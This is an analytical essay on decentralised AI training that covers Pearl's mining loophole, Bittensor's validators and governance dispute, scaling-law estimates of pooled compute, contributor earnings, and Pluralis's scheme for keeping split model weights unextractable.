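A network can check work rigorously and still reward the wrong work. Bitcoin miners earn coins by performing vast numbers of otherwise useless calculations, which makes the shared ledger expensive to falsify. Pearl, a blockchain launched in late April 2026, instead uses matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in neural networks, and was meant to let mining also do useful AI work. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reports that the cloud company Together AI partnered with Pearl in May and offered one model at more than 25 per cent below its usual price, with Pearl's coins offsetting the discount.

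*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, June 2026) showed that the Pearl network also rewards pointless arithmetic. Pearl's software verifies that a miner multiplied two matrices correctly, but the miner chooses the matrices, and the check doesn't depend on where they came from. Basu wrote a mining program that multiplied random numbers, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Pearl's own reference code also generates random matrices.

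Basu then examined 8,012 machines in a pool that supplied about 21 per cent of the network's computing power. All of them could have run AI models, but the dominant mining program contained no recognisable AI code. Real AI work would have slowed mining by an estimated 10 to 30 per cent, so miners had good reason to leave it out.

Basu concludes that the whole network, equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090 cards drawing 112 megawatts, did no useful AI computation. The loophole certainly exists, since the design allows it and Basu's program used it, but the conclusion about the whole network is less certain. It extrapolates from one pool and one program, and Basu concedes that a search for recognisable text can miss hidden code. The mining rush may also have hurt the people whom decentralised training is meant to help. Rental prices rose 38 per cent for cheap graphics cards and 15 per cent for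 data-centre chips, a difference Basu attributes to Pearl.

Tom's Hardware's article on the preprint, *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, quotes no response from Pearl. The protocol's designers, including Pearl's chief executive, Omri Weinstein, had already acknowledged that miners choose their own inputs, and Pearl plans contracts in which customers would supply the matrices. Basu also answers the objection that Together AI's discounted model is useful work by saying that Together AI runs the model on its own chips and uses the coins only to subsidise the price. In late September, the Chinese-language news report *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* (方, 2026) cited early analyses which found that most of the network's computing power was still doing unpaid work.

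Paying miners only for jobs from customers would not be enough to close the loophole. Demirel (2026) argues in *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work* that miners can pose as their own customers and get their money back as miners. Demirel proposes an unrecoverable tax on every payment, so that inventing customers costs money.

Gauntlet avoids Pearl's mistake because it pays for lowering the loss on real text, which random numbers do not do. However, somebody has to hold the model, choose the text and measure the loss.

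### The validator's power

On Bittensor, several validators can score the same peers. Each validator stakes tokens, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work, and a consensus procedure combines the validators' scores to set payments. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, however, the validator with the largest stake chose which peers' updates entered the model and supplied the saved weights from which newcomers started. Peers could change their own software, but if they didn't apply the updates this validator chose, their weights would drift away from the validator's and their payments would fall.

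Lidin and colleagues expect that future versions could decentralise these two jobs as well. Those systems would still need a common version of the model. In an earlier experiment, they let the peers' and validators' copies drift apart, and it became hard to tell whether a poor score came from poor work or from differences between the copies.

In practice, checking brings back a central party, the validator, but it has less power than the owner of a cluster. Peers store their updates where others can read them, so anyone with the test text and enough hardware to run the model could repeat the measurements and expose a biased validator.

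CHORUS needs no validator because neighbours vote, but more than half of every node's neighbours must be honest. That is a reasonable assumption for hospitals that know one another. In a permissionless run, one person can register many nodes, so a majority of nodes may belong to very few people. Weighting votes by stake stops people from gaining votes by registering more nodes, but gives the most influence to whoever owns the most tokens. In 2026, Sam Dare and Jacob Steeves, two of Gauntlet's inventors, fell out over who really controlled Bittensor.

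## How much computing power could be pooled

A decentralised training run can fail for lack of chips even if it needs little communication and its participants are honest. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The best argument that AI inherently requires such concentrated computing power is that one large training run produces a better model than any number of small ones.

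### A thousand small runs or one large one

Researchers measure the benefit of scale by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to their losses. OpenEuroLLM, a project funded partly by the European Commission, published one in August 2026. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives the lowest loss that a run can reach with $C$ FLOP as

$$L^{*}(C) = 1.030 + 60.894\,C^{-0.084}$$

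The first number is a minimum that more computation cannot lower, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term shrinks slowly as computation grows, by about 18 per cent for a tenfold increase.

Suppose that a thousand groups can each supply 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 500 times less than Covenant-72B used. If each group trains its own model, each model reaches a loss of about 2.08, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of one in eight. If the groups pool their computation to train one model with 10²⁴ FLOP, it reaches a loss of 1.62, or a probability of one in five. Training separately wastes most of the computation because every model has to learn the same grammar and common facts.

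An older law gives a similar answer. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to more than 400 models, and it became known as the Chinchilla law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained

$$L(N, D) = 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658} + 482.01\,N^{-0.3478} + 1.8172$$

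for a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training text. Under this version a run does best with about 20 tokens per weight. A budget of 10²¹ FLOP then trains 2.9 billion weights on 58 billion tokens, and 10²⁴ FLOP trains 91 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens.

| Scaling law | Loss of each separate model | Loss of the pooled model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | 2.08 | 1.62 | 0.46 |
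| Chinchilla, refitted | 2.31 | 1.96 | 0.35 |

The two rows come from different texts and tokenisers, so only the differences are worth comparing. Both laws rest on experiments far smaller than 10²⁴ FLOP. The OpenEuroLLM researchers found that their law held when extrapolated roughly tenfold, but do not know whether it holds much further.

Differences much smaller than these seem to matter in practice. OpenAI recently published the losses of its base models, and Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 on the same text. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, though Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss was the only cause. In the same data, the loss barely changed between GPT-4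 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the size of GPT-4.5. The laws describe only pretraining, so they leave out whatever a group can gain afterwards.

### Pooling without a single owner

Computation enters both laws only as a total, regardless of who owns the chips. The laws are therefore a strong reason for a thousand small groups to train one model together, but not for them to hand the work to one company.

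A scattered pool loses some efficiency as nodes join. Under Epoch AI's rough rule, a run with 1,000 nodes needs about 3.8 times as much computation as a centralised one, so 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP would in a centralised run. The OpenEuroLLM scaling law then gives a loss of 1.69, which keeps about 85 per cent of the gain from pooling the computation instead of splitting it into a thousand separate runs.

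The same arithmetic applies to the decentralised projects. Covenant AI, Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research have each trained their own models instead of pooling their computing power, so their contributors lose some of the benefit of scale.

The conclusion that one party must own the pool depends on a further premise, that a company can always assemble more chips than a crowd can. A company with investors can buy or rent chips, while a network has to persuade many separate owners to take part, check their work, and usually pay them.

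### Epoch AI's projection

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest runs of any kind, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest centralised runs were growing about fivefold a year.

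If the gap is $G$, and the two kinds of run grow by factors of $r_d$ and $r_c$ a year, they draw level after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (r_d / r_c)} = \frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5.0 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000.

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was trained with about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range. The largest training run of known size is still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By this measure, the gap is still about 1,000-fold.

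The real gap is probably wider, because newer models are likely to be larger and their developers rarely publish the figures. Chips were scarce in early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips, when a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000. By the end of that year OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI puts the training speed of one Microsoft site, in Atlanta, at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed it could complete 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 5,500 times the computing power used to train Covenant-72B. Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4 would give a larger figure, about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

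The table shows how long decentralised runs would need to catch up from December 2026 under different assumptions.

| Gap | Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Yearly growth of the largest runs | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20× | 5× | 5.0 |
| 5,500 | 20× | 5× | 6.2 |
| 5,500 | 20× | 3.3× | 4.8 |
| 5,500 | 14× | 5× | 8.4 |
| 5,500 | 4.7× | 5× | Never |

The third row allows for a slowdown at the frontier. Part of the fivefold yearly growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow overall growth after 2027. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's estimate that longer runs contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year. Without that contribution, growth would be 5 divided by 1.5, or about 3.3 times a year.

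The last two rows give reason to doubt the growth of decentralised runs. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years averages about 14-fold a year, but most of it came when the runs were tiny. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024. Covenant-72B used eight times as much about 16 months later, which implies growth of about 4.7-fold a year, slightly slower than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that decentralised training has been catching up lately.

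The largest of these decentralised runs was about a thousandth of the size of a model that was already eight months old. This undercuts the claim by the cryptocurrency investor Jake Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, that a decentralised network is training "frontier-scale models". Epoch AI's historical growth rates lend some support to his other claim, that the network is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

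The gap in speed is similar. Epoch AI credited the Covenant-72B network with about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is 300 times slower than the Atlanta site. The actual run was much slower, at about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, based on the number of tokens that Lidin and colleagues report for each round and the 21 minutes a round took. The difference may be because Epoch AI's figure is close to the rated speed of all the network's chips, which chips never reach in training. Epoch AI's figure for Atlanta already allows for this, so comparing it with the run's actual speed makes the site more than 4,000 times faster.

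### How large a pool could get

Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how far decentralised training could grow. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days that speed would yield

$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is similar to the computation used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3, but about 4 per cent of that used for Grok 4. The estimate is generous, because Folding@home's machines could work independently, whereas machines training one model have to exchange data.

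The second network is Bitcoin. Epoch AI estimated its infrastructure at about $30 billion by multiplying the network's speed by the cost of new mining equipment per unit of speed. Mining machines cannot train AI models, so Bitcoin is only an example of how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

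Together, the two ceilings would allow runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. Epoch AI writes that the current rate of growth could therefore last three to six years. But by its own figures, runs grow 20-fold a year, which would use up that margin in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Decentralised runs would hit either ceiling well before they caught up with the frontier. Epoch AI's conclusion that they will not reach it this decade is therefore better supported than its own reasoning suggests.

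Pearl is a more recent example of a network that pays for computing power. Basu estimated that it had attracted the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s within about two months of its launch. At their rated speed of 36 trillion FLOP per second each, these would be nearly five times as fast as Folding@home at its peak. Coins can evidently attract consumer hardware quickly, even if Pearl's miners did nothing useful with it.

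The world has enough chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of those in operation. A training run of 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 500,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2.5 per cent of the stock, if they trained with 8-bit numbers at 30 per cent of their rated speed. Epoch AI's rule gives a sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes, which would raise the requirement to 3 million H100s, or 15 per cent of the stock. That is nearly twice as many chips as OpenAI was using for all its work.

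Few of the remaining chips are idle. Many are used to run cloud services or select the posts and advertisements people see, and the leading developers are bidding for more. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an xAI-built data centre of about 300,000 H100 equivalents and part of a second one. Rental prices for graphics chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and grow fourfold each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, which might let others catch up, but much less computing power would be left for anyone else to pool.

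### What contributors could earn

Better methods for training over slow connections will not close the gap by themselves, because the large companies can use them too. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo for its own data centres, and both Google and Meta have published a good deal of research on such methods. These companies' chips are newer than most contributors', and the links between their sites are far faster.

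The graphics cards in gaming computers are often idle but expensive to run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, an RTX 4090 under constant load draws 350 to 450 watts, which costs $40 to $50 a month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Salad, a company that rents out consumer graphics cards, lists more than 60,000 of them in use each day and charges customers from 2 cents an hour. Electricity for a 4090 costs 5 to 7 cents an hour, although the lowest prices probably apply to weaker cards. Owners also receive only part of what customers pay. Tom's Hardware estimated in 2021, when Salad's network mined cryptocurrency, that the company had passed on about 14 per cent of its revenue to them. At that share, a customer would have to pay 38 to 49 cents an hour for the owner of a 4090 to break even.

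Training is an even harder market, because the competitors are data centres. An RTX 4090 is rated at about 83 trillion FLOP per second, so matching the rated speed of one H100 takes 12 of them. The 12 cards draw 4.2 to 5.4 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100, and their electricity costs 63 to 81 cents an hour. The Pluralis-8B training run did only 63 per cent as much training per unit of rated speed as an H100 cluster. At that efficiency, the electricity needed to match an hour of training on one H100 would cost $1.00 to $1.29.

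Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a chip as fast as an H100 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. After electricity, that leaves between 21 cents and $2.00 an hour to share among 12 cards, or roughly $13 to $120 a month for each, before the network takes its share and without counting wear or the rest of the computer. A student who already owns a gaming card might accept this, but the income wouldn't justify buying one. Where electricity is expensive, the bill could exceed the income.

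Owners of data-centre chips, by contrast, could rent them out at the market price instead of pooling them. Universities may be the exception, since they already own a mixture of older and newer chips and rarely run them to make money. Luo and colleagues, whose project would link such machines, say that one unsolved problem is how to give participants a reason to keep contributing.

Newer chips may also erode the advantage that scattered machines have in reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating text. Epoch AI rates chips by how many long AI-agent tasks they could handle at once, which depends heavily on memory and on fast links between chips. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's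 GB300 should handle eight times as much of it as the older H200, although in a test with one large model it reached only about half its calculated speed. Gaming cards have little memory and slow links, so they are likely to fall behind faster in this kind of work than their rated speed suggests.

### The computing spent before the final run

A pooled network that could match a company's final training run would still lack most of the computing the company uses. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

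They repeated the estimate for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

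These are shares of spending, not FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The estimates are also rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose computation Denain and Wu had to guess. Still, if OpenAI's share is typical, a network that pools enough chips for a frontier model's final run can match only about a tenth of what a company spends to develop one.

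A follower can avoid part of this cost by copying what works. Covenant-72B used a network design modelled on Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma tokeniser and a public collection of web text, so Covenant AI did not have to develop these itself. For the same reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

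Experiments may also be easier to distribute than the final run. Many are small training runs that one participant can finish alone, without fast links to other participants or a shared set of weights. But the results are useful only if someone compares them and decides what to try next. A volunteer with one graphics card also cannot test whether an idea still works in a model with 70 billion weights.

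### Whether a smaller run is still useful

Decentralised training can be worthwhile without reaching the frontier. Epoch AI expects better algorithms and cheaper computing to keep decentralised runs from falling very far behind, and thinks these runs could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist. It adds that such models would limit what regulators can achieve by monitoring large data centres.

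Cheaper chips will help only slowly. Heffernan cites Epoch AI's estimate that computing performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computing after 5.8 years and a thousand times as much after 17. Much of the remaining improvement has to come from better algorithms. Covenant-72B nearly matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the computation, but more than two and a half years later, when LLaMA-2 was far behind the leading models.

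Scaling laws suggest that if a crowd's training runs stayed a thousand times smaller than the largest ones, the gap in loss would shrink as both grew. On the OpenEuroLLM curve, going from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.46, while going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ lowers it by only 0.26. Even a small gap may matter, though, if the last few hundredths separate a model that produces new mathematics from one that does not, as Pachocki's account implies.

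A network the size of Folding@home could in principle train a model of GPT-4's scale. With modern training, such a model would be good enough for many everyday purposes, such as summarising documents or answering questions about a company's records. It would compete mainly with models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can already download and which Epoch AI describes as not too far behind the leaders. Someone who only wants a good model to run has little reason to pay for the electricity to train another, so contributors would need some further benefit, such as a share of the income or a say in what the model learns.

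## Who steers the run and who holds the model

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B gave contributors little say in what the models learned.

### The decisions in a run

Someone has to choose the text, the network, the learning rate and the rules for joining, and later decide whose work counts, when to stop and what to do with the weights. The table shows who made some of these choices in the two runs.

| Decision | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
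|---|---|---|
| Training text | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Network design | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Learning rates | Covenant AI, which changed them twice during the run | Pluralis |
| Minimum hardware | Covenant AI | Pluralis, which could change it during the run |
| Whose work counts | A validator applying Covenant AI's scoring method | Pluralis's admission service, and its machines that did the averaging |

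Some of these choices determine what the model will be good at. Lidin and colleagues report that the final phase of pretraining used about 27 per cent instruction text, 20 per cent synthetic web text, 15 per cent code and 13 per cent mathematics, with ordinary web text making up the rest. Gauntlet scored updates partly on the text it had assigned, so a contributor who trained on a different mixture would have risked losing income.

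Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model offline, and it is in this stage that a model learns which requests to refuse.

Participants would need time and expertise to share decisions such as changing the learning rates. When too few participants joined, Covenant AI held one rate level for 450 rounds of about 21 minutes, or six and a half days, which was long enough for a vote. Expertise would have been the harder problem. When progress later stalled, voters would have had to judge whether to lower another rate, change the data or wait, and owning a server does not give someone the knowledge to make that choice.

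Contributors influenced the first change only because fewer of them joined than expected. Any of them could also have left with a full copy of the weights and continued training with different settings, but without the other participants' chips.

### Agora's admission service

Pluralis kept more control over its run. Avraham and colleagues concede that "this run was not decentralized" and needed specific Pluralis machines, though they also write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. They eventually want a protocol that works without central orchestration, so Agora already stores the run's progress in a table spread across the participating machines.

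The Authorizer is the single service that admits machines and assigns them to stages. It can check whether a machine has enough memory and bandwidth, whether other machines can reach it, and whether Pluralis has barred its owner. If the machine passes, the Authorizer gives it a signed digital credential with an expiry time.

When two machines connect, each checks the other's credential without contacting the Authorizer, so training does not constantly depend on the service. But the credentials are short-lived, and Pluralis can remove a machine by not renewing its credential. If the company stopped renewing credentials altogether, the remaining machines would presumably refuse to work with each contributor whose credential had expired. Pluralis can also change the hardware requirements, the rate of admission and the maximum size of the run while training continues.

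The run depended on Pluralis in other ways too. Contributors sent in their weights, but only Pluralis's machines averaged them, because a contributor who left during the averaging would have spoiled part of the result. Pluralis also hosted the monitoring services, which collected figures from every machine and alerted its staff to problems.

These arrangements have sound engineering reasons, since an open run needs some way to keep out faulty and hostile machines. A public dashboard let contributors follow the loss, the number of machines and their own scores, but Pluralis still made the decisions.

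### Putting the rules on a blockchain

Nous Research has handed more of the coordination of its Psyche network to a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the contract records who is taking part, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers that decide who trains on which text and who checks the work. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes such runs as coordinated without human intermediaries.

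The description fits the procedure but not the choice of what to train. For Consilience, the 40-billion-weight model, Nous chose a design based on DeepSeek's and planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. It emphasised computer code by expanding about 0.2 trillion tokens of it to 1 trillion. It also decided to leave the final phase of curated text out of the main version, because it thought such text might limit the model's creativity, and to release a second version that included it. In the later announcement, Nous again chose the project, which was to build the next model in its Hermes series from a 36-billion-weight model made by ByteDance.

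Nous Research also decided who could join at first. Its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says the test network would begin with approved machines only. A smart contract can stop an operator from breaking the rules partway through a run, but contributors have a say only if the rules give them one.

### The Bittensor dispute

An operator can depend on someone else's network, as Covenant AI did on Bittensor. Bittensor consists of subnets, which are separate projects, each with its own owner and token. The network regularly creates new coins, called emissions, and distributes them among the subnets to pay for work.

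Sam Dare announced on 9 April 2026 that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor, and he made four accusations against Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's replies from the next day.

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He had no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in three subnets that were not running, which affected emissions as any sale would |
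| He removed the team's power to moderate its community channels | Dare had closed the channels himself. Steeves temporarily stopped him from deleting criticism |
| He withdrew support for the subnets' infrastructure | He did not know what this meant |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales were under 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The two accounts are partly compatible. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains that people who stake coins in a subnet steer new emissions towards it. A large holder can therefore reduce a project's income by selling, without any special privilege. Steeves may be right that he has the same rights as any other holder, and Dare may also be right that Steeves's sales hurt Covenant AI.

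Dare's broader charge was that Steeves controlled the network's upgrades, and Steeves did not answer it. Bittensor's official documentation supports part of the charge. *Governance* says that upgrades go through the Triumvirate, which holds three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that "there is no on-chain voting today". According to Blockworks, any two of the three keys can approve an upgrade, the holders are foundation employees whose names are not public, and Steeves was the foundation's chief executive until February 2026.

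A very small group can evidently change Bittensor without asking anyone else, but this does not prove that Steeves directs the group. Unchained reports a stronger claim from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day of Dare's announcement, that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled and that the other two key holders signed within minutes. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that other subnet owners publicly rejected Dare's version of events, though their own projects depend on the network's reputation.

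The quarrel also hurt contributors who had no part in it. The Block reports that Bittensor's coin fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, which reduced the value of any coins they had earned and kept.

### Who would get a vote

Bittensor once had a senate in which its largest stakeholders could vote, but has removed it from the software. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes a replacement that was not yet in use. Up to 20 approved people would submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree to a proposal within seven days. It would then go to at most 32 reviewers, who would have up to two days to block it.

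Sixteen of the reviewers would hold the largest stakes, and the other 16 would own successful subnets. A proposal would take effect by default, so if a different person filled each seat, 17 of them would have to vote against it to stop it. The owner of a subnet like Covenant AI's might win a seat, but the people who supplied its chips would not have one unless they also held a large stake or ran a subnet. The process could take nine days, which is longer than Covenant AI kept its learning rate constant.

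Steeves has also proposed tying ownership of each subnet to how long people commit to locking up their tokens, so that outside investors could take a subnet over from an owner they distrusted. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, the takeovers would apply to subnets more than a year old and would still need a privileged transaction to enable them. Blockworks reports that Steeves's roadmap sets a target of full decentralisation by about December 2027.

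These plans concern the network, and a vote on an upgrade is different from a vote on what a model should learn. Contributors to a run could still vote on questions that require less expertise than setting the learning rate, such as whether to train on medical records or publish the weights. But if votes were proportional to computing power, the owners of large servers would dominate.

### Three ways to hold the finished weights

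After training, control of the model depends largely on who holds the weights. The table compares the three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can take a copy | Who can limit its use | Who can halt or correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company keeps the weights | The company | The company | The company |
| The operator publishes them | Anyone | Nobody, once copies circulate | Each user, for their own copy |
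| They stay split among participants | Nobody, if the protection holds | Whoever sets the network's rules | Enough participants acting together |

A company that keeps the weights can refuse customers, correct mistakes for everyone at once and pay contributors out of its income. Contributors get only what their contract provides, and they can't check the model themselves or keep using it after a dispute.

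Publication gives them that independence. Covenant AI released the final model and several intermediate versions under the Apache licence, which allows anyone to modify them and use them commercially. A participant who disliked the later changes to the learning rates could restart from an earlier version. However, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* warns, in connection with Chinese models, that publishing the weights of advanced models could spread dangerous capabilities to groups that no government controls.

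Pluralis's plan to pay participants out of users' fees depends on keeping the weights split, so that nobody can assemble a complete copy.

### How Unextractable Protocol Models work

Splitting a model into stages does not protect it for long, because a participant could copy the layers of one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different stage, until they had them all. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, after the general term for one person posing as several participants. Their defence, Unextractable Protocol Models, makes stages copied at different times incompatible.

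Each stage finishes by multiplying its results by a table of weights, $V$, and the next stage begins by multiplying them by another table, $U$. The model's answers depend on the product of the two, so both tables can change as long as the product stays the same:

$$V U = (V T)(T^{-1} U)$$

Here $T$ is a table of random numbers, and $T^{-1}$ is its inverse, which cancels it out. The network repeats the following steps at regular intervals:

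1. One stage generates a random $T$, works out the inverse and sends both to the next stage.
2. The first stage replaces $V$ with $VT$, and the next replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$.
3. Both stages delete $T$ and its inverse.

Suppose $V$ and $U$ are single numbers, 6 and 5, whose product is 30. A change with $T = 2$ makes them 12 and 2.5, and a second change with $T = 4$ makes them 48 and 0.625. The product is still 30 after each change. But someone who copied the first stage after one change and the second stage after two has 12 and 0.625, whose product is 7.5.

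To repair the mismatch, the attacker has to know the change made in between. A single number would be easy to guess, but for Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model that Long and colleagues used in their tests, $T$ has 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million entries.

A participant sees the most recent $T$ at its own boundary and could use it to convert a copy by one time step, so new participants have to wait two steps. In a transformer, each stage also depends on the changes at both its boundaries, so an attacker has to collect all the stages within three consecutive steps.

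### What the protection costs

Long and colleagues changed Llama 3.2 1B and another small model 10,000 times. At 32-bit precision, perplexity moved by less than 0.01. In lower-precision formats, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. Keeping a high-precision master copy on each machine and applying the changes to that copy prevented this.

With a change every 30 seconds, the method slowed answering by about 3 per cent, used about 0.1 per cent more bandwidth and needed 10 per cent more memory on the graphics card. One change took only 0.05 seconds, so the 3 per cent probably includes a separate change at each of the model's 16 layers. In training, with a change every 100 steps, the method added 1.6 per cent to the time. All these figures come from simulations on a single machine.

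The training tests used GPT-2 models, the smallest of which has 124 million weights, and 1.9 billion tokens of text. The final loss with the changes was 3.27 for the smallest model and 3.17 for the largest, compared with 3.28 and 3.16 without them.

However, these tests used Muon. The method suits optimisers that keep one running average of the gradients, but Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which keeps two. Researchers at Macrocosmos found that the traffic between stages can't be compressed as much with Muon. Pluralis would therefore have to show that it can protect the weights and compress the traffic in the same run.

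### What collusion could undo

The protection assumes that most participants are honest, but an attacker needs far less than a majority to break it. Suppose that the attacker controls a share $p$ of the machines, and that the network keeps $R$ copies of each of $S$ stages. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a complete, compatible model over $n$ changes as

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q^{S}\right)^{n-2}, \qquad q = 1 - (1-p)^{3R}$$

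where $q$ is the chance of holding a copy of one particular stage at some point during three consecutive steps.

A network with 32 stages and 15 copies of each has 480 machines. If it changes its weights every 30 seconds for 40 days, an attacker with 2 per cent of the machines has just under a 1 per cent chance of success, but one with 3 per cent is almost certain to succeed. These estimates assume that the network shuffles machines between stages at every step, which gives an attacker many chances. Long and colleagues recommend leaving each machine in its stage instead, which would make this attack much harder.

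Even then, 32 confederates, one in each stage, could copy their layers at the same moment, and the copies would fit together. They would make up less than 7 per cent of the network. Strictly limiting how many stages one person can serve would not prevent this, although the confederates would have to be placed in the right stages.

The operator is better placed than any contributor to obtain the whole model. Pluralis had machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B, so its machines together held all of it throughout the run. Changing the weights would not have protected against this, since the company's pieces all came from the same moment. Contributors would have to trust the company or take over its stages and its admission service.

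Other attacks do not need matching copies. An attacker can feed the same text through the network at two different times, compare the intermediate results and calculate the missing change. Long and colleagues argue that the network can easily prevent this.

They also tested whether someone with all the stages, copied at different times, could repair the model by training it further. The mismatched version of Llama 3.2 1B was as bad as an untrained network, and making it useful again took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch. This would deter a small group, but a rival company that already planned to train a similar model might still want to save up to 40 per cent of the computation.

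Hiding the weights does not prevent people from copying the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. According to Transformer, senior officials in the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of doing this with American models. Anyone who can buy access to a split model could try this too, so its owners would be no better protected from distillation than a company that sells access to its own model.

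### The case for a responsible operator

Some people value concentrated training because it makes developers easy to find and hold responsible. Epoch AI points out that computing power is easy to track when it sits in a few large data centres or in sites joined by dedicated fibre-optic links. Many proposals for regulating AI depend on this tracking and would become harder to enforce if thousands of scattered machines could train a leading model.

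Governments already act through AI companies. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns about cyberattacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve customers one by one in the meantime. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but such an order would work only if whoever received it could carry it out.

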